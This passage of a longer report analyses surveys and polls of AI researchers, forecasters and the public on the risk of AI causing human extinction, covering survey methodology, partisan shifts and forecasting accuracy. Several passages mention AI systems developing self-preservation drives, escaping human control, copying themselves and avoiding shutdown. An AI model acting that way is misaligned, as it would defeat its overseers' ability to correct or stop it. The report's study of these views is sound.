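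This 3% can't be worked out from the 5% from Grace and colleagues, or vice versa, because the 3% is a share of people, like the 73% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll, and the 5% is a probability. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but all worry most about fake news because it is already happening. A survey like UCL's would find that nobody names extinction, and one like AI Impacts' would find a median of 5%. If instead 34 of the 1,000 were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the UCL method would give 3.4% and the median probability would be zero.

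An open question about people's greatest worry also produces small percentages for nearly every answer. The UCL team asked about misinformation in a closed question as well, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of researchers were concerned about it. That is almost nine times the share who named it as their greatest worry. Researchers outside the 3.4% who named existential risk may therefore still have been concerned about extinction. However, existential risk ranked sixteenth, with about a third as many mentions as malicious use.

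The figures also depend on where the line between categories falls. Fear of losing control over advanced AI could count as existential risk, as "alignment and control" or as "disempowerment", which had another 1.0%. These three categories add up to 8.4%, but that is an upper limit because the percentages in the full list add up to about 137%, so some answers must have gone into more than one category. Karanam acknowledges that the sorting involved subjective judgement and that more people worried about control than about existential risk as such.

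The two surveys agree on present harms. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. Researchers can think the most likely harms are mundane and still give extinction a probability that would be alarming for any other technology. Pinker may have been right that most of them were not losing sleep, since few people would over a 5% chance of something that might be decades away, but that doesn't mean they consider the danger imaginary.

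### Objections to the 5% figure

In January 2024, news stories reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several AI researchers objected, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their complaints. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Critics suspect that this funding shaped the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part, saying that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions mention extinction without specifying how it would happen.

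In the FAQ, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, to raise the response rate and so reduce bias. This is only partly reassuring, since a researcher can share a funder's outlook without trying to please anyone. It is more reassuring that her team has put the anonymised data and the full list of questions online, where critics can look for signs of bias. The UCL team has a point of view too. Karanam calls the results a corrective to "media hype" and says the language of existential risk grew out of a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

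Dietterich also disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. His objection applies to the question about five outcomes, but respondents could answer the three extinction questions without making that assumption, and the average answers to those were higher. Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, but a more specific survey might not have produced more reassuring answers, because the one question that named a mechanism, loss of control, drew the highest answers.

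The 85% who never replied are a bigger problem. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results suffer from non-response bias and the true median is below 5%. Grace has several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

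This last result is the most convincing, because people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their opinion. But it can't rule out bias from the absence of researchers who objected to the whole exercise, as Dietterich and Dreyfus did. In 2024 AI Impacts offered people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent what such research might lead to.

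Of every 100 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023, about 15 answered, and 58% of those, or roughly nine people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For the median of all 100 to be at least 5%, about 41 of the 85 who didn't answer, or just under half, would also have to put the chance at 5% or more. The median would therefore still be at least 5% if the nonrespondents were somewhat less worried than the respondents. If only a third of the nonrespondents would have given 5% or more, the median for all 100 would be below 5%, though not necessarily close to zero.

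Some known imbalances in who replied push the estimates in opposite directions. Women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates, but they have no figures for the ethics conferences.

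Surveys by other teams give some idea of how much the result depends on AI Impacts. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the same two machine-learning conferences, whose median estimate of the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguistics researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In 2023, the polling company Generation Lab found that 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where people will end up with AI. These results are milder than the one from AI Impacts, but in each survey serious concern extended beyond a small fringe.

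Respondents who write "5%" may also mean something far smaller. In one experiment, changing the format of the question drastically lowered the public's estimates. Grace thinks a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. If the 5% were a mistake that reflection exposed, their figures should have been lower.

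Grace's biggest concession is that the 5% doesn't refer only to extinction. Her team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include anything that would amount to the end of humanity, so the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The headlines about wiping out humanity therefore overstated the findings.

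Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully before answering, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that they did. Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and recommends more dedicated analysis instead of acting on exact figures. She thinks they are useful mainly because even rough guesses are enough to disprove what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If nobody in the field were worried, the public would have a good reason to relax.

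### Who counts as an expert

The skill needed to publish a machine-learning paper may have little to do with judging whether a future machine would escape human control. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part in the survey. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical ideas, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

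Respondents tended to fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other expects advanced AI to be more like an uncontrollable agent that develops a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

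The camps overlap more than their labels suggest. While 43% of respondents thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and critics who call the danger real but exaggerated hold both.

Many respondents did not know the arguments they were judging. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about survival and resources, or knew only the term. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

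Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement, but the evidence is thin. Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and found no clear sign that the warnings changed anyone's mind. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the theory. The more worried participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so the sceptics were not the only ones with gaps in their knowledge.

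The sample was also small. It included perhaps ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing.

If knowing the arguments matters most, AI safety specialists are the obvious people to ask. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk studies asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in AI Impacts' survey. Some attendees had different events in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not be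 a bad future.

People go into AI safety because they think the danger is serious, so their high estimates are unsurprising. Those estimates still deserve attention, since this group has spent the most time on the question. But their median doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general, and calling both groups "experts" obscures a fivefold difference between their estimates.

Lists of famous people's views are weaker evidence than any of these surveys. The computer scientist Ramez Naam listed AI researchers who were not worried, beginning with Etzioni, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Scott Alexander responded with a list of eminent researchers who were worried, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about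 its early arrival. His list can refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but it can't show how many are, because he chose the names for their opinions.

Journalists collect p(doom) figures like those of Hinton, Amodei, LeCun and Yampolskiy because the speaker is famous or the number is startling. A little-known researcher who says 5% is unlikely to be included, so these figures are a poor guide to what researchers in general think. Someone with access to the names behind AI Impacts' 2023 survey could list about 270 published AI researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. They could also list more than 1,100 who put it below 5%.

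## Opinion polls of the public

In June 2026 a poll found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In September one poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and another found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The pollsters asked different questions, so opinion probably didn't change as much over the summer as these figures suggest. Measuring whether people are becoming more worried would require asking the same question repeatedly.

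### One question since 2023

Long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Much of the available data comes from YouGov, a polling company that draws its samples from an online panel of volunteers. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 adults it asked on 3 April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all (YouGov, 2023).

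The questions just before that one could have raised concern. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov redesigned the poll and ran it with 1,000 adult citizens the following week. Respondents first considered the end of humanity from any cause, then saw AI in a list with eight other threats. The 10% who called extinction by AI impossible skipped the question about concern. The total concerned was again 46%, so the earlier questions probably hadn't inflated the first result.

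Concern then fell. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults a year later. By June 2025, YouGov's figure was 43% again. A YouGov sample of about 1,100 has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the drop from 46% to 43% may be chance, but the drop to 36% is too large to be chance. The public was no more worried at the end of those two years than at the beginning, although AI had improved a great deal and prominent scientists had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction.

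The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

This partisan gap seems to be recent. A Clearer Thinking study using October 2025 data found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. When YouGov asked 2,177 citizens in February and March 2026 whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar reversal in trust. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who had confidence in AI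 to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Donald Trump returned to office between those surveys and has promoted AI since. Some people may be judging AI by who is promoting it, though none of these polls tested that.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried that it will end humanity. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, concern reached 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Age probably explains part of this, since young adults are more likely to say they understand AI, and in 2023 those under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over. People are also poor judges of what they know, and the Rutgers survey found a gap between how much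 people knew about AI and how much they thought they knew. Still, these results don't fit the idea that people fear AI only because they have never used it.

### AI beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose the most likely causes of human extinction, up to three, from a list of eleven (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The table compares the results with the share who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause in April 2023.

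| Cause of extinction | Concerned, April 2023 | Among three likeliest, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI ("Robots / artificial intelligence" in 2025) | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Respondents could express concern about more than one threat, and one in ten Americans was concerned about all nine on the 2023 list. A quarter said they were concerned about aliens. When people could choose only three threats, almost no one chose aliens. AI's share fell by about two-thirds, putting it behind asteroids, while nuclear war's share fell far less. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults for the most likely cause of extinction, and about 4% named AI.

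A limit of three choices can also hide concern. In the 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats used a choice on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer left for anything else. Republicans picked AI more often than Democrats did (18% to 12%), but they may not have feared it more.

In the 2023 poll, only 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending at all, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more convincing than the general statement that includes it. AI researchers' answers to Grace and colleagues about loss of control were inconsistent in the same way.

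### "Concerned", "likely" and "at risk"

Pollsters who ask about AI alone still get very different majorities, depending on what they ask people to agree to. The 27% comes from The Argument, an online magazine that polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, with results presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The 63% comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The rest had no answer.

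| Poll | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 46% |
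| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a small risk | 78% |

Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction could truthfully agree with the last three statements and reject the first four. Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to accept because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival might never do so.

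Even the meaning of "likely" varies between polls. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The headline figure in later polls halved by June 2026 and then more than doubled by September, but the question had changed, so these figures don't show whether fear itself fell or rose.

Landymore (2026) reported the Politico poll for the website Futurism under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That majority includes the 26% who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the share is 37%. People describe their feelings more mildly when they can choose the words. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from that spring, 54% said that advances in AI made them feel cautious and 23% said scared.

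In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Critics who mock the warnings as a Robopocalypse are therefore describing the main worry of only a third of the public. But because the poll made respondents choose between the two, many who chose human misuse may fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

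Answers about what to do depend just as much on the options offered. Politico's respondents could say that AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, or that development should continue for its benefits. They preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted to slow down, while only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that more people preferred slowing to stopping. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought so. Most Americans seem to want slower progress, and some of them choose a pause when a poll doesn't offer slowing down as an option.

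### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

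Coxon's post followed at least four resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and about 1 million people saw his message in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon was less senior than several of these people, but his post had about 18 times as many views as Leike's.

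Politicians reacted within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that the Democrat Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. President Trump continued to dismiss the fears.

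Lichtenberg's first explanation for the reaction is that Americans had already turned against the industry for other reasons. In February and March 2026, a majority came to oppose data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. In one survey, 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Geoffrey Hinton had no such resentment to build on when he left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. Hubinger may also have made a difference, because a senior researcher who confirms the charge while still working at the company is harder to dismiss than one who has just left.

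### How a warning spreads

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When one person expresses a fear, others hear it and find it a little more plausible, and some of them repeat it, which makes it more plausible still. The belief can grow this way without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

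People can get caught up in a related process, an information cascade, even if they reason well. Suppose people take turns saying whether some danger is real. They start out thinking the chances are even, and each has a private hunch that is right two times in three. The first two say the danger is real. The third person's hunch is that it isn't, but two hunches outweigh one. The odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, that the danger is real, so she says so too. The fourth person knows that the third would have agreed whatever her hunch was, so her answer tells him nothing new. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him.

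After a thousand people have spoken, the crowd's opinion rests on the hunches of the first two. Both would say "real" four times in nine if the danger were real and one time in nine if it weren't, so their agreement gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which the other 998 speakers don't change.

Neither process requires the original warning to be false. A cascade spreads a true belief just as fast if the first two speakers are right, and it can spread reassurance in the same way. Showing that a fear of AI went viral therefore explains its popularity but doesn't show that it is mistaken. Credibility depends on how much the first speakers knew, so the 110 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma. Viewing a post doesn't mean endorsing it, and many people read this one to mock it.

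The public's answers have the same limitation as evidence. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If people are worried because researchers told them to be, the polls reflect the researchers' opinion and shouldn't count as an independent source. However, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which complicates this explanation a little.

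### Whether the posts changed opinion

Public First began its interviews for Politico a few days after the posts spread. Its 63% measures opinion during the controversy and doesn't show what the same people would have said in August. Comparing it with The Argument's 27% doesn't show whether opinion changed either, because the questions differed and one poll sampled registered voters while the other sampled all adults.

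YouGov's repeated question is a better guide, but the 19-point rise among liberals covers three years. Some of it may well have come before September, given the partisan gap YouGov found in the spring on its question about "a technology". Attitudes to AI in general had also worsened by then. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

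Quinnipiac asked that question again after the posts, and the figure was 53%. This is the most direct before-and-after comparison, and it shows no increase. But the question is about harm in daily life, so people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

Other results point to rising concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. Both reports cover AI's risks or impact in general, of which extinction is only one part, and neither can separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of other news. To measure the post's effect, a pollster would need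 to have asked the same people about extinction in August and again in late September, and even then any change could be due to Amodei's essay or the reaction in Congress.

### Belief without priority

Fear of extinction seems to have little influence on which issues voters care about most. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Most of the 6% must therefore have had other reasons for choosing AI, perhaps jobs or electricity bills.

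A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care about AI, so the headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. People also support precautions when pollsters ask about them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support is lower when the question names a more specific downside. Only 43% told Politico's pollster they would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead.

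Some respondents may not be very serious about their answers. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, but most of them presumably kept saving for retirement. Others may be serious but expect the danger to come late in their lives or after their deaths. In Rethink Priorities' poll, more than twice as many people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years as within ten. Neither explanation is evidence about the size of the risk, but both suggest that polls can find widespread belief in a catastrophe long before that belief becomes a political force.

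Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they feel AI's effects themselves, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. There is some sign of this with AI and jobs, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already made the most difference. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that people won't treat AI as a priority until there is a crisis.

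## Studies that put the same questions to experts, forecasters and the public

Measuring how far researchers and the public disagree requires asking both groups the same question. Headline figures from different questions can't show the gap, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may also be "very concerned" about it. The few teams that have asked both groups the same questions mostly asked about topics other than extinction.

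### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel that it recruits by picking home addresses at random. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups' answers.

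The Pew Research Center counted people as experts if their work related to AI and they had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to meetings on finance, government and ethics, so the pool included the kind of ethics researchers who Margaret Mitchell said were missing from AI Impacts' survey. Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% took part. Few answered the first invitations, so Pew waited until the academic year began and then offered a $25 gift card. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the results represent only the people who replied.

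| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
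| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

The question about the country gives the cleanest comparison, because everyone was judging the same thing. On that question, 17% of adults expected a positive effect, 39 points fewer than experts. The public is less gloomy than that figure suggests, because another 33% expected good and bad effects in equal measure and 16% weren't sure. The remaining 35% expected a negative effect, compared with 15% of experts.

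Some of the gap reflects the high proportion of men among the experts, which the totals imply was about three-quarters. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's.

The experts were not more optimistic than the public on every subject. Among experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

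Pew's comparison contains no result on extinction. Its chapter on specific worries, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, covers false information, impersonation, misuse of data, bias, lost jobs, weaker human contact and people not understanding what AI can do. The experts' optimism about the next twenty years doesn't show what they think about extinction, since a person can expect AI to do good and still fear a small chance of catastrophe, as many of the optimists in AI Impacts' survey did.

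The experts' answers are also two years old. Pew Research Center has since repeated some of the questions, but only with the public. In its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expect fewer jobs, up from 64%.

### The extinction tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked about extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants discussed their forecasts with each other, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

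In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the study, explains that it separated extinction from catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

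The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe was nearly six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median is a rough method, but it suggests that experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction and superforecasters about a sixth. The two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

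Within the tournament, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI also varied, from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the bottom and top 5% of answers and a few answers of exactly zero. The medians of 3% and 0.38% show little of this variation. The 3% is also not directly comparable with the 5% from Grace and colleagues, because their question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

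Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, "neither side materially moved the other's views." This is surprising, because two people who respect each other's judgement and hear each other's best reasons should each treat the other's disagreement as a sign of having missed something. Their estimates should then move closer together.

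The background material for participants listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. Experts may have been reluctant to give a number far from one their colleagues kept giving. But the superforecasters had the same list and ended up far below 5%, so the list can't have had a strong effect on everyone.

### Why the two camps disagree

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposing views on the risk. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

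The organisers asked both sides to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that answering one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

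So the camps can't have been disagreeing mainly about the next few years, or the events of those years would settle more of the argument. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything else. The concerned group gave more weight to reasoning about what a machine more capable than people would do. A test result in 2029 can't easily overturn either starting point.

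The two groups were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Those outcomes go well beyond extinction, and few people have firm views about a future so remote, but the sceptics' answer suggests that many of them thought the danger was real but distant, or that it would probably stop short of an existential catastrophe.

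### How the nearer forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

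The forecasts were most clearly wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four results, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

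One surprise at 2.3% doesn't discredit a forecaster, since about one in 43 events given that probability should happen. Four look much worse. If they were independent, their combined probability would be 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But they weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong. Counting them as a single miss is fairer, and the Olympiad alone gives a ratio of about 3.7. An observer who started equally confident in the two groups' views of AI progress would then be about 79% confident in the experts'.

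How much this should raise a superforecaster's estimate of extinction depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose one forecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving dangerously powerful AI a 38% chance of existing by 2100, and extinction a 1% chance if it does. If faster progress persuaded this forecaster that such AI was certain to come, the estimate would rise only to 1%. Suppose another arrived at 0.38% from a 3.8% chance of such AI and a 10% chance of extinction if it comes. The same change of mind would raise this forecaster's estimate to 10%, more than three times the experts' median. A bad record on capability therefore matters much more for people who dismissed extinction because they thought AI would stay weak than for people who thought powerful AI would be manageable.

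The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both expected far more progress than there was in cheap green hydrogen and in machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so they hadn't been too cautious about technology in general. The institute found no correlation between how accurate people had been and how high they put the long-term risks, so picking the better forecasters can't settle whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

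Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. This rule does well because most things change little from year to year. But it would give extinction a probability of zero every year, even in the year it happened, so a good average score is weak evidence that a method predicts rare disasters well.

People who are very worried about AI aren't necessarily poor forecasters of it. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance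 that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, so this group's better results on AI tests don't prove that they understood AI better than the tournament's experts.

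### The expert panel in 2026

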